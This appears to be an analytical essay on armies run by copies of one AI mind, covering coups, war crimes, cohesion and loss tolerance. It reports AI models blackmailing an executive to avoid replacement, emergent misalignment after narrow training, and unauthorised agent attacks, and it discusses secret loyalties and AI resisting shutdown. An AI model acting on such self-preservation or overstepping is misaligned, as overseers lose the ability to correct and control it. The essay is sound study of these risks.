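In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that designers should make AI agents obey a broad set of laws even when their principals tell them not to, especially when the agents work for governments. They want to avoid "AI henchmen", which serve their principals loyally and break the law when that helps. Their standard has the advantage that legislatures and courts write the rules, rather than a company. It also seems compatible in principle with the Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses, because a model that refused only unlawful orders would still follow every lawful one.

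It can be hard to tell whether an order is lawful. An order to fire on peaceful protesters is easy to recognise as a crime, but a coup may consist largely of orders that look harmless, such as parking across a road near parliament. If 20 copies of a mind each receive one such piece of the plan, none has enough information to refuse. Units that pooled what they knew could put the pieces together, so a pooled mind might be better at refusing than separate copies of an equally law-abiding mind.

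Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar favour law-following AI too, but they add that in a constitutional crisis, the authorities themselves may disagree about what the law requires. A leader with good AI advice could also write justifications designed to persuade the machines. Current military systems avoid these problems by following instructions and leaving human operators responsible for legality. If the machines judged legality instead, people would have to trust them in the cases where the law is least clear.

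They recommend that several independent groups try to get the models to assist in a coup, and that auditors with access to the models' inner workings and training data search for secret loyalties. In a force of copies, the results would apply to every unit, but every unit would also have any flaw the testers missed.

### Forces drawn from several developers

Another proposal is to use more than one mind. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that governments buy military AI from several independent developers, mainly so that a secret loyalty in one company's AI could not spread through the whole army.

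Using models from several developers would restore some of the independence in the earlier calculation. This makes it easier to block a plot that needs every unit, but harder to block one that needs only half of them. If four developers each supply five of the 20 units, and each developer's model refuses the order with probability 0.1, independently of the others, an order that needs every unit goes through 66 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for one mind and 12 per cent for 20 independent units. But if blocking the order takes 11 refusals, at least three of the four models have to refuse, which happens only about once in 270 attempts, compared with once in ten for one mind.

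It is uncertain whether the models would decide independently. Experiments on AI "hive minds" found that models from rival companies often give similar answers to open-ended requests. Models seem to differ more in their willingness to pick targets. In the Vals AI test, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, marked at least one target in 79 per cent of responses to plain requests, while Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 did so in 36 per cent. Two models from one company may differ more than models from two rivals, so an army that wanted variety would have to test for it, because buying from several suppliers would not guarantee it.

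There may also be fewer suppliers in future. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect rising costs to reduce the number of leading developers. And if one company's AI designs most of the machines, they could share weaknesses even if they carry different manufacturers' names.

Whether refusal stops a coup depends heavily on what the refusing units do next. If one model in four obeys the plotter, he has a quarter of the army, which may be more than enough if the rest stands aside. In Moscow some tank crews went over to the other side, and at My Lai Thompson was ready to fire on his own army. Machines that resisted a coup in this way would be a stronger check than machines that only stopped, but few governments would want to buy an army that might fight them.

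### The power to refuse

Hegseth's charge about a veto fits a shared-mind army better than a contract clause. One soldier's refusal usually changes little, but if every unit refuses at once, the government has no army. Suppose two candidates claim to have won an election, and each orders the army to protect the capital from the other. Human officers might split between the two or wait for a court to rule. A shared mind would commit the whole army to one side or to neither, depending on how its developers had trained it to interpret election law, perhaps years earlier.

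Mistaken refusals would also do more damage. If independent soldiers wrongly refuse a lawful order one time in ten, then in a force of 20, two refuse on average and the other 18 carry on. If one mind controls the whole force and makes the same mistake at the same rate, every unit refuses a tenth of the time, and one of those times might be during an invasion. This makes the Pentagon's concern about a model that stops cooperating in the middle of an operation reasonable, whatever one thinks of its treatment of Anthropic.

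Designers can limit this power by restricting how the units can refuse. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to decline to take part, but not to resist through deception, sabotage or evading shutdown. An army that followed the same rules could refuse to join a coup but could not stage its own, even for principled reasons. Its government could still switch it off and install a more obedient model, although replacing the model across a whole army would take time and might alert a legislature or a court.

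The remaining option is to leave refusal to people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officials or need the approval of several senior officers, and a judge might be able to veto them. If three officers had to approve an order and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing, they would block it 27 per cent of the time, even if every machine under them always obeyed.

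The United States may soon have to decide how many people should hold that power. According to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*, the Pentagon plans to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer by October 2027, though support in Congress is uncertain. A handful of officers who approve orders would be a weaker check than thousands of soldiers, and a president could more easily fill their posts with loyal people. But unlike the machines, the officers could reach different decisions from one another.

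## Violence against civilians and prisoners

Much of the violence against civilians and prisoners in war is not ordered, so soldiers' ability to refuse criminal orders does not prevent it. A patrol that has just lost a man to a roadside bomb may beat the next villager it meets, even though its officers would have forbidden it. A shared-mind force would lack some of the causes of such violence.

### Crimes that nobody orders

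In *The Commander's Dilemma* (2018), the political scientist Amelia Hoover Green argues that commanders need people who will kill when told to, but training that makes recruits readier to kill also makes them harder to restrain. Punishment can't solve this alone, she argues, because officers can't watch everyone. Groups that keep teaching their fighters why they are fighting and whom they must spare tend to be more restrained. Her main case is the civil war in El Salvador, where left-wing rebels put great effort into political education. About 5 per cent of the complaints to the UN's truth commission were against the rebels, and about 85 per cent were against the state's forces and their allies. Education doesn't explain all of this difference, because the rebels also depended on villagers for food and shelter.

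Designers might escape the dilemma by training a shared mind both to kill and to hold back, but present methods are not that precise. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained the AI model GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave hostile or harmful replies about a fifth of the time to a set of test questions on unrelated subjects. Training a model to kill might weaken other restraints in the same way, though that is a guess based on a very different task.

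Greed is another cause. Jeremy Weinstein argued in *Inside Rebellion* (2007) that rebel groups with money from minerals or foreign sponsors attract recruits who want quick rewards, and then struggle to discipline them. Renamo, a rebel group in Mozambique, was notorious for looting and killing civilians. The National Resistance Army in Uganda had little money to pay recruits, attracted more committed people and treated civilians better. Machines have no use for looted goods, and a ministry that copies its soldiers doesn't depend on who volunteers.

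In *Rape During Civil War* (2016), a study of 91 civil wars, Dara Kay Cohen found that armed groups that abducted recruits or forced them to join were more likely to commit widespread rape. Drawing on interviews with former fighters in Sierra Leone, she argues that gang rape created bonds among frightened strangers who had no reason to trust one another. Copies of one mind would not be strangers, so they would not need violence to create these bonds.

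Human commanders also tolerate crimes they haven't ordered. Elisabeth Wood, who studies wartime rape, distinguishes rape that commanders order from rape they tolerate, often because they would lose their troops' loyalty if they punished it. The commander of a shared-mind force would have no such reason to tolerate crimes.

### What troops in Iraq reported

Revenge and fear are harder to measure than recruitment, because they depend on what has just happened to a soldier. The best-known figures come from a US Army mental health team that surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq between August and October 2006, and for the first time asked how they treated civilians. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) reports that about 10 per cent said they had damaged Iraqi property, or hit or kicked a civilian, when it was not necessary. Soldiers who were very angry,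 had seen heavy combat or showed signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to have done so.

According to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported that 41 per cent of soldiers and 44 per cent of marines would allow torture to save a comrade's life.

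The survey team chose units that had seen the most combat, according to an Associated Press report in the Sun Journal, so these figures probably overstate misconduct in the army as a whole. But soldiers may have left out some of their own offences, even though the survey was anonymous, which would make the figures too low. The questions about the troops' own conduct covered insults, blows and broken property, so the answers don't show how often soldiers murdered anyone.

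After the survey results came out in May 2007, General David Petraeus, the American commander in Iraq, wrote to his troops that their values distinguished them from the enemy (U.S. Army, *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*). The next survey, a few months later, found about as much misconduct as before. One general then ordered ethics training for every soldier under him. Officers taught their subordinates in small groups, and those subordinates then taught their own. Each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes and used clips from war films to start a discussion. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) compared random samples of soldiers from one brigade, 397 before the training and 421 about three months after it.

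| Soldiers who said that they… | Army survey, 2006 | Army survey, 2007 | Brigade before training | Brigade after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| had insulted or cursed non-combatants | 37% | 34% | 30% | 21% |
| had damaged property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% | 14% | 5% |
| had hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 44% | 41% | 42% | 64% |

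The fall in hitting and kicking was small enough to be chance, but the other changes in the brigade were too large for that. The army could not assign soldiers to training at random, so something other than the training may have improved their conduct. Time in Iraq alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because among soldiers elsewhere in the country, those who had been there longer behaved worse.

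Combat experience was the strongest predictor of mistreatment. After adjusting for age, rank and mental health, Warner and colleagues found that each extra point on a 45-point scale of combat experience raised the odds of mistreating a civilian by about 7 per cent, so ten extra points roughly doubled them. Post-traumatic stress disorder had no separate effect. This supports the view that combat itself causes much of the violence that nobody ordered. But if an hour or so of discussion could cut property damage by almost two-thirds, a fair comparison would match machines with both well-led and badly led soldiers.

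### Machines without fear or rage

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin used the 2006 survey to argue that machines could observe the laws of war better than people, though he did not expect them to behave perfectly. A robot need not protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure of a target. Designers can leave out fear and anger. Robots can also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin thought this had contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

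Self-protection is his strongest point. In the earlier example of the truck at a checkpoint, a copy had to be 90 per cent sure before it fired, because killing a civilian counted as nine times worse than missing an attacker. If a missed attacker could destroy only a machine, killing a civilian might count as 99 times worse, and the threshold would rise to 99 per cent. A soldier whose own life is at stake can hardly be expected to reason that way. But if the checkpoint protects a barracks full of people, the machine has much less reason to wait.

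Some of the causes of war crimes that Arkin lists, such as revenge and frustration, depend on the soldier's emotions. Others, such as unclear orders or pressure for a high count of enemy dead, come from superiors and could affect a machine just as much, which weakens the argument. If designers rewarded a shared mind for enemy deaths, it might learn to count dead civilians as enemies even though it felt no hatred.

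He also lists reasons why people kill civilians in war, including genocide, collective punishment and the removal of boys who might fight later. He calls these ways of thinking "alien to current artificial intelligence efforts". Their absence in machines offers little protection when the violence is ordered, because the person giving the orders may be acting out of hatred. His claim may also be less true now, because today's language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of revenge. It is unknown how much of that would affect their conduct in combat. Machines can also do harm without anger or orders. Nobody told the hundreds of AI agents in the unauthorised attack METR investigated to join it, although they were attacking computers, not people.

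The law protects anyone who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, a later essay by Arkin, lists recognising such people among the profound technical problems still to be solved, and supports a moratorium on such systems until they meet international standards. In 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut pleaded by gestures with a Ukrainian drone, and its human crew spared him and led him to Ukrainian lines. To do the same, an autonomous drone would have to understand his gestures and have somewhere to take him.

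Arkin also proposed giving robots something like guilt, which would make them more cautious after a wrongful killing. A critic in IEET's *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?* objected that such a system would act only after an atrocity, and that few battlefield situations are similar enough for a robot to apply the lesson. If the robots were copies of one another, though, what one learned could at least be passed to all the others.

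In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked whether killing by robot is wrong even when the robot obeys the law, because it fails to respect the enemy's humanity. He thought the strongest version of that argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a tool its commanders use to kill, what counts as disrespect depends largely on convention, though Sparrow thought even that kind of disrespect was enough to justify a ban. A shared mind that made its own judgements would be closer to a killer than to a tool, so the strongest version might apply to it, even if those judgements made it more careful.

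### Judgement and mercy

International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and to call off an attack if they expect it to harm civilians excessively in relation to the military advantage. *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Acheson, 2025), written for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, argues that AI can't make these judgements. It quotes Bonnie Docherty of Harvard Law School, who says that telling a fighter from a civilian or from someone surrendering requires reading people's intentions from clues such as tone of voice and body language.

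Paul Scharre described such a judgement to 80,000 Hours. He and two other Rangers were patrolling a ridge in Afghanistan when a man walked towards them. They lost sight of him before they could see whether he was armed. Scharre moved to where he could see the man again and aimed his rifle. The man was talking, perhaps to his goats or by radio to fighters nearby. A supposed herder had already reported on Scharre's unit by radio. Then the man in Scharre's sights began to sing. Scharre thought that nobody would sing a report on enemy positions, so he relaxed and later left.

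Scharre doubts that a machine would have picked up on this. A program that looked only for weapons and radios would have missed it. But a general-purpose AI model might know that scouts don't usually sing, and if it understood Pashto, it might have settled the question sooner. Scharre could hear the man clearly but knew little Pashto beyond the word for "stop".

Paul Scharre told a story at Stanford about a mission near the Pakistani border, where a girl of about five or six circled his team's position with a herd of goats (Stanford News, 2019). In his book *Army of None* (2018), he writes that she was scouting for the Taliban. He believes the law allowed the team to shoot her because it sets no minimum age for combatants, but nobody on the team considered it. His reading of the law is open to argument. If he is right, a machine that obeyed the law and had no other constraints might have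 killed her, so following the law more closely than soldiers do would not always spare more people.

The legal scholar Joanna Wilson wrote in 2025 that human emotion is an important check on violence when the law is hard to apply. But the same emotions produce both restraint and abuse. A soldier who would never shoot a child may kick her father the day after a friend dies. The Iraq surveys counted such abuse, but nobody has counted the times soldiers held their fire when the law allowed them to shoot. Anyone comparing machines with people therefore has only anecdotes about how emotion restrains soldiers.

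### Massacres on command

The emotions of people ordered to carry out a massacre can hinder it. In August 1941 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, watched his men shoot prisoners near Minsk and was shaken. The SS then developed vans that killed with exhaust gas, partly to spare the shooters. Pity and exhaustion changed the method but did not stop the killing, which suggests that they are weak restraints on a determined regime, though a less determined one might give up sooner. A shared-mind force without pity would not need to change its methods to spare the shooters.

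Acheson goes further, writing that AI would not hesitate or challenge a commanding officer and would do as its programmers had told it. In the same submission, Acheson also warns that AI weapons could behave unpredictably. Both dangers are real, but perfect obedience makes ordered violence easier, while unpredictable behaviour leads to harm that nobody ordered. The claim about obedience no longer holds in general, because AI models have refused requests from government agencies.

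Soldiers can also report crimes they witness. The abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison in Iraq, came to light because a soldier there, Joseph Darby, gave investigators a disc of photographs in January 2004. Most soldiers might have kept quiet. Arkin quotes the 2006 survey as finding that 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. For soldiers, this suggests more willingness to report than Warner and colleagues' count does, but either figure leaves many who might report a crime, and one may be enough to expose it. If 50 people see a crime and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will, compared with 2 per cent if one mind decides for all 50.

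Victims, satellites and journalists would still supply evidence. But courts often need insiders to show who gave an order, and a machine that a government can wipe is a poor substitute for a soldier who fears punishment and will testify in return for leniency.

### A mind that keeps records

A shared mind might document violence against civilians and prisoners better than any human army has, because every unit could keep a complete record of what it saw, which orders it received and why it fired. Arkin suggested that robots working beside soldiers could monitor everyone's conduct and report violations, and that their presence alone might prevent some. A shared mind with values of its own could also refuse a criminal order and, if its commanders allowed it, warn villagers before an attack or treat the wounded.

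At Nuremberg in 1947, American prosecutors tried the leaders of the *Einsatzgruppen*, the SS units that had shot more than a million people, mostly Jews. The prosecutors presented their case in two days, almost entirely from the killers' own reports, and won convictions. They had those reports because Germany had lost the war and the Allies had captured its files. A government that stays in power and keeps its machines' records can seal or alter them. To serve as a witness, a shared mind would have to send its records to someone outside the chain of command, such as a court. Hundreds of copies would not corroborate one another as human witnesses do, because anyone able to edit the common record could change every account.

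Responsibility also depends on whether the violence was ordered. Acheson asks whom a court should punish when an AI system kills civilians, since it can't imprison a machine. The candidates include the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer. Arkin answers that a human must always be responsible. That works fairly well for an ordered massacre, because a general whose machines did what he told them can't blame a few undisciplined soldiers. When a machine kills by mistake, many people may have contributed while each acting reasonably, and no one is obviously guilty under the law.

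### One rule for every unit

Human soldiers don't all apply the rules in the same way. In *Dialoguing with the US Military on the Ethics of Battlebots*, Goertzel (2009) describes talking to a fighter pilot who had to memorise hundreds of rules of engagement, which changed often with politics. The pilot said that nobody could remember them all in flight, so pilots relied partly on intuition. Goertzel had also worked on a military simulation whose soldiers behaved unlike real ones because they followed doctrine, while real soldiers departed from it when the situation called for it. He thought an AI could recall every rule and might also learn when to depart from one.

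Perfect recall of a rule would be an advantage when the rule is right. In the 2006 survey, 17 per cent of soldiers and marines agreed that all non-combatants should count as insurgents. In a force of copies, either all units or none would begin with that belief. If a wrong belief like this entered the common rules, no unit would find it strange.

Something similar may already have happened with software that advises people. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, although officers knew it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The officers said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database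 for cross-checking intelligence. Scharre also warned about algorithms that label people as fighters because of their phone contacts, movements or social media. He told 80,000 Hours that someone can escape a weapon that targets tanks by climbing out of the tank, but has no similar way to escape a weapon that targets people.

A single software update could also correct every unit overnight. The ethics training in Iraq took about seven weeks to deliver, after two annual surveys had shown the problem, and some soldiers still misbehaved afterwards. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and human armies sometimes learn that a rule is bad because their own soldiers object to it. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, warns that AI systems may sometimes be as unreliable as people while their errors are harder to locate and correct. Renic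 is writing about systems that advise leaders on whether to use force, but the difficulty would be greater for an army with no independent soldiers to object. For very risky uses of AI, Scharre suggests comparing a system's conclusions with those of a different algorithm trained on different data. An army that did this would no longer rely on a single mind to decide who is a combatant.

The same update could also make the rules more permissive. A general who wants his troops to treat every man of fighting age as an enemy has to persuade thousands of people, and some of them may talk to a journalist. With a shared-mind force, he would only have to change one instruction. An army could require several officers to approve each change, as it might with orders, but that would also delay correcting a rule that was causing civilian deaths.

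## Cohesion under fire and tolerance of losses

The fear and anger that lead some soldiers to abuse civilians also make armies run away. Beaten armies usually give up while most of their soldiers are still alive. A force's break point is the share of losses at which it stops fighting, flees or surrenders. It depends on cohesion, the force's ability to keep acting together under danger and loss. Theories of cohesion usually assume that soldiers do not want to die. A copy of a shared mind may care much less about its own destruction, so it could keep fighting long after human soldiers would have fled.

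### Why soldiers hold or run

Charles Ardant du Picq's *Battle Studies* is the classic account of fear in battle. Du Picq, a French colonel who died of wounds in August 1870, thought self-preservation was among the most powerful human instincts and that discipline could restrain it only for a while. He describes two groups of soldiers in the Crimean War who came round a mound of earth and met ten paces apart. Neither had a decisive leader, and each man expected to be fired on as soon as he raised his rifle, so they threw stones at each other. When more troops appeared on one flank, one group fled and the other opened fire.

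Du Picq admired the Romans because they planned for fear. They executed cowards, but they also fought in relays. Their most reliable men waited close enough to help but far enough back that watching the fight did not wear them down. The Greeks sometimes stood 32 ranks deep because they believed the rear would push the front forward. Du Picq thought this was a mistake because fear spreads backwards, and the rear ranks won't advance towards something that has just stopped the men in front.

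In 1948 the sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz tried to explain why German soldiers had fought so stubbornly in a war they were losing. They credited the "primary group", the few comrades a soldier lived with and saw every day. They argued that he kept fighting as long as the group gave him company, esteem and a sense of safety, and that Nazi convictions played only a slight part. Fritz (1996), in *We are Trying... to Change the Face of the World*, notes that Shils and Janowitz hedged this claim by acknowledging a hard core of fervent Nazis and a widespread belief, until quite late in the war, that Hitler meant well.

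The historian Omer Bartov objected that on the Eastern Front these groups did not survive long enough to explain much of the army's cohesion. A corporal quoted by Fritz wrote in autumn 1941 that his company had lost 75 per cent of its men. Replacements arrived among strangers, yet the army fought on for more than three years. Bartov attributed this to ideology that soldiers had absorbed at school, in the Hitler Youth and in the army. A review of his book *Hitler's Army* in Not Even Past describes faith in Hitler as the main thing that kept them fighting. Bartov also stressed terror, since German military courts executed more than 10,000 of the army's own men. *Psychology of “comradeship” in Hitler’s armies* (2023) relays the historian Thomas Kühne's objection that the small-group theory makes the typical German soldier look free of Nazi and racist beliefs.

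Fritz supports Bartov with soldiers' letters and diaries, though he finds in them both hatred and hope for a united national community. The letters show that some soldiers thought this way, but not how many, or whether such beliefs kept them in place under fire. In *Collections* (2026), the historian Bret Devereaux writes that morale, a soldier's attachment to the cause, gets him to the battlefield, while attachment to his fellows keeps him there. He agrees that the German army stayed cohesive after losses that must have destroyed its primary groups. He suggests that long-serving soldiers come to share a professional identity, and so can rely on strangers who have been through the same training and hardship. Xenophon's Ten Thousand, a Greek mercenary army assembled from ten smaller bands, held together in this way on a long march under constant threat.

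The much-repeated claim that most soldiers don't shoot is too poorly supported to show how much an army would gain from machines that always fire. It comes from the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall, who wrote in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that no more than about a quarter of American infantrymen in action fired their weapons. He said he had learned this from mass interviews, but in 1988 the historian Roger Spiller showed that Marshall could hardly have held as many as he claimed. An officer who had accompanied Marshall did not remember him asking who had fired, and his surviving notebooks contained no count of who had. Devereaux reports the usual modern verdict that Marshall's work is shoddy where he didn't invent it, though he happened to be right about what motivates soldiers.

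### Inequality and coercion

The political scientist Jason Lyall links desertion to how a state treated its soldiers before the war. In *Q&A with Members*, an interview published by the research network EGAP, he says that nearly every army in a conventional war since 1800 has been multiethnic, with five ethnic groups on average. To calculate his military inequality coefficient, he multiplies each group's share of the army by a score for its treatment and adds the results. The scores are 0 for full inclusion, 0.5 for discrimination and 1 for violent repression. If 60 per cent of an army comes from a favoured group, 30 per cent from a group that suffers discrimination and 10 per cent from a repressed one, the coefficient is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.25.

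Lyall's *Divided Armies* (2020) tests this measure of inequality on 250 conventional wars. According to the publisher's summary, relayed by Arab News, armies with higher inequality had more desertion, defection and casualties, and used more violence against their own troops. The book traces some of those casualties to officers who expect their soldiers to slip away. These officers choose simpler tactics that leave fewer chances to escape, and those tactics get more people killed.

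Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable XII-11*, praise the data, which a separate team of students checked for errors. But Reiter also points to exceptions such as the African-American Tuskegee Airmen and the Japanese-American 442nd Regimental Combat Team, which were among the most effective American units of the Second World War although the country mistreated both groups. Another reviewer, Yuri Zhukov, notes that the outcome of a battle depends on internal divisions in both armies, so one side's coefficient is not enough to explain it.

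Some armies station "blocking units" behind the front to stop their own soldiers from fleeing. About a third of the armies in wars since 1800 have done so, according to slides by Lyall and Zhukov. Their *Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War* (2025) compares Soviet divisions month by month during the Second World War, using the number of secret-police officers attached to each as a measure of coercion. When that number doubled, an average division had about two fewer soldiers missing each month and about three more killed. A smaller share of its soldiers won medals for bravery, which the study treats as a sign of initiative.

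Two similar divisions fought side by side near Leningrad in 1941. The 168th had 57 officers who stopped deserters on the roads and sent them back to the front. The 90th had only one such officer, and it fell apart as it retreated. Coercion can evidently keep an army in the field for a time. But across 75 wars, countries that used blocking units were less likely to win, perhaps partly because armies already in trouble are more likely to use them.

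Lyall and Zhukov argue that coercion makes soldiers behave more alike. It keeps reluctant soldiers in line and discourages keen ones from going beyond their orders. Copies of one mind would also behave alike, but not from fear of punishment, so their Soviet evidence is no reason to expect the copies to lack initiative.

### Which causes would disappear

Du Picq complained that military theorists imagined the soldier as "an impassive pawn", which he thought existed only in libraries. A machine running a copy could fit that description much better. Copies waiting behind the front would not lose their nerve as they watched others being destroyed, so a commander would need reserves only for tactical reasons. The enemy could not break up their primary groups, because a replacement would know how its neighbours thought before it arrived. It would also have the professional identity that Devereaux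 describes, without years of service.

Ethnic grievances would disappear too, but Lyall's findings don't show that an army needs uniformity. An army of five groups that the state treats equally well also has an inequality coefficient of 0, and Lawfare's review of his book concludes that armies fight better when they include diverse groups. Devereaux warns that a cohesive unit also stays together in a mutiny. A shared mind might come to resent its own treatment, in which case every unit would belong to the mistreated group and the coefficient would be 1. If the mind stopped believing in the war, all its copies would have the same reason to stop fighting.

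Forces also give up for reasons that have little to do with feelings. In a 1987 study of defeats in twentieth-century battles, the American analyst Robert McQuie found that forces had usually given up because the enemy had outmanoeuvred them, and much less often because of their losses. Machines cut off from fuel, ammunition and spare parts will stop fighting however brave they are. Victor Madej, whom Fritz cites, thought that German cohesion itself came from good organisation and training. A force of copies would still need someone to organise its supplies.

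### What the loss of a copy costs

When a vehicle carrying a copy of the shared mind is destroyed, the force loses the vehicle and whatever that copy has learned since it last sent its memories elsewhere. The rest of the mind survives in the other copies, whereas a human soldier who dies has no copy to carry on. A mind that thinks of itself in this way can weigh the loss of a unit against what the force gains by it.

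If a vehicle worth $1 million has a 40 per cent chance of being destroyed when it attacks an enemy gun, the expected loss is $400,000. The attack is worth making if its commanders value the gun's destruction at $600,000, although few human crews would accept such odds calmly. But if the copy of the mind controlling the vehicle has watched a village for three weeks without being able to report, and its observations are worth another $1 million, the expected loss is $800,000. The vehicle should then hold back until it has sent them. An enemy that jams the force's radios therefore gives each copy a reason to be careful, because a copy that cannot report is harder to replace.

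The three kinds of shared-mind force would lose different amounts when units are destroyed. Units under a single controller hold few memories of their own, so the force loses little more than the machines, unless the enemy reaches the controller. A force with a pooled mind would also lose any memories the destroyed units had not yet shared. Separate copies that rarely communicate would lose the most.

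The Strategist's *The danger of AI in war* (2024) argues that AI lacks the human instinct for self-preservation, and that this instinct opens the way to diplomacy. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't test the claim, which is too broad. Any system that pursues a goal has some reason to keep itself working, because a destroyed machine can't continue the task. But a copy may have no reason to survive when its loss would serve the goal better.

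Some AI models have acted as though they wanted to avoid replacement. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave models access to a fictional company's email, where they learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Many tried to blackmail him, including Claude Opus 4 in 96 per cent of runs. The setting was artificial, and the models may have been protecting the goal they had been given or acting out a familiar story. The threat was also to the model's whole role in the company, not to one copy among many. A shared mind might accept the loss of a thousand vehicles without hesitation and still fiercely resist deletion of the original.

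### What would still limit losses

Armies already accept heavy losses of cheap machines. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence institute in London, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. Even when nobody is on board, price limits the losses a force will accept. No air force could afford to lose American Reaper drones at that rate. In the spring of 2025 the Houthi movement in Yemen shot down seven Reapers, worth more than $200 million in total, in less than six weeks.

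The replacement rate matters as much as the price. If a factory supplies 20 units a day, a force of 1,000 can lose 20 a day for as long as the factory works, but if it loses 40 a day, it will be gone in 50 days. The same is true of human armies, but a recruit takes about 18 years to grow up and months to train. A new copy needs no training, so the part of the machine that takes longest to make would limit how fast the force could replace its losses.

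A mind capable of a soldier's judgement may need scarce processors, and putting them in every vehicle would make each vehicle expensive to lose. The force could instead keep the processors in a distant data centre and control cheap vehicles by radio, but then it would have to protect the data centre and the radio link.

A captured unit could do the force more harm than a destroyed one. A prisoner of war may refuse to talk, whereas an enemy who captured a working copy of the shared mind could restart it and question it as often as he liked, or test which tricks fooled it. A force might therefore abandon an attack that risked leaving damaged units behind, or sacrifice more units to recover them. Human losses also limit armies by turning voters against a war, which lost machines may not do.

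The mind's own values are the hardest limit to predict. A mind that sees losing a copy as no worse than forgetting an evening would sacrifice copies freely, while one that sees each copy as a separate life might be as reluctant to lose them as a good officer is to lose soldiers. Its designers could influence which view it takes, but nobody has shown that this view would hold through months of combat.

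### How much a higher break point is worth

Du Picq distrusted mathematics in the study of battle because soldiers get frightened. His objection has less force if one side never feels fear. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published the simplest useful model during the First World War. He assumed that each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemy units still firing. A larger force therefore has two advantages, because it fires more shots and the enemy has to destroy more units to defeat it.

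Let *A* and *B* be the numbers of units on each side, and let *k* be the number of enemy units that each unit destroys per minute. In a short time *t*, side A loses *kBt* units and side B loses *kAt*. When *A* falls by a small amount, *A*² falls by about 2*A* times that amount, which here is 2*kABt*. *B*² always falls by the same amount as *A*², which is Lanchester's square law.

If a human force of 1,000 breaks after losing 30 per cent, the square of its size falls from 1,000², or 1,000,000, to 700², or 490,000, a drop of 510,000. To win, an opposing force that never breaks must start with a square slightly larger than that drop. The square root of 510,000 is about 714, so 715 units are enough, provided that each fights as well as a human unit. When the human force breaks, the square of the opposing force's size is 715² − 510,000, or 1,225, so 35 units are left.

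| Units that never break, at the start | Left when the human force breaks | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 715 | 35 | 95% |
| 750 | 229 | 69% |
| 800 | 361 | 55% |
| 900 | 548 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 700 | 30% |

The smallest force that can win takes very heavy losses, and adding a few more units reduces them sharply. To get half its machines back, a ministry would need to send about 825. The number needed to win also depends on when the humans give up. It would take about 436 units if the humans broke at 10 per cent losses, and about 867 if they held on until they had lost half their number.

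These figures rest on strong assumptions. Every unit must be able to see and hit every enemy from the start, and switch to a new target at once when it destroys one. Terrain, surprise, reinforcements and differences in skill play no part. The same difference in courage matters far more if the battle is a series of duels, as in the front rank of an ancient army. Equal opponents then lose units one for one, so the human force breaks after 300 losses, and 301 units that never break can beat it.

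The square law also fits history poorly. J. H. Engel found in 1954 that it matched the record of American strength on Iwo Jima in 1945, but he had almost no daily figures for the Japanese. It did not fit well in later studies of land battles from 1618 to 1905 and of the Second World War battles of Kursk and the Ardennes. The 30 per cent figure is also only an illustration. Dorothy Clark, who studied American infantry battalions of the Second World War, concluded in 1954 that they had broken at such different levels of loss that no single percentage could serve as a breaking point.

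Of the forces in these studies, the Japanese garrison on Iwo Jima came closest to never breaking. The Americans captured only a few hundred of its roughly 21,000 men during the battle, and nearly all the rest died. The defenders inflicted some 26,000 casualties but still lost the island to a much larger force. The battle shows that people can come close to having no breaking point without sharing a mind.

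### Retreat, waste and care

Running away can save an army. In the calculation, the beaten side still has 700 soldiers and the victor has 35 machines. If the 700 regroup and attack, the square law predicts that they will destroy all 35 machines and lose about one soldier. The machines are also too few to pursue the soldiers, and a fleeing army is usually most vulnerable during the pursuit. Devereaux notes that at Hastings in 1066, the English king's household troops became isolated because they held on after the rest of the army had broken.

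A force that never panics could retreat in good order once staying was no longer worth the losses, rather than fight to the last unit. Devereaux notes that cohesive human units can also withdraw together and remain dangerous. But someone has to allow the retreat. Hitler forbade his Sixth Army to break out of Stalingrad in the winter of 1942, and about 91,000 survivors were taken prisoner.

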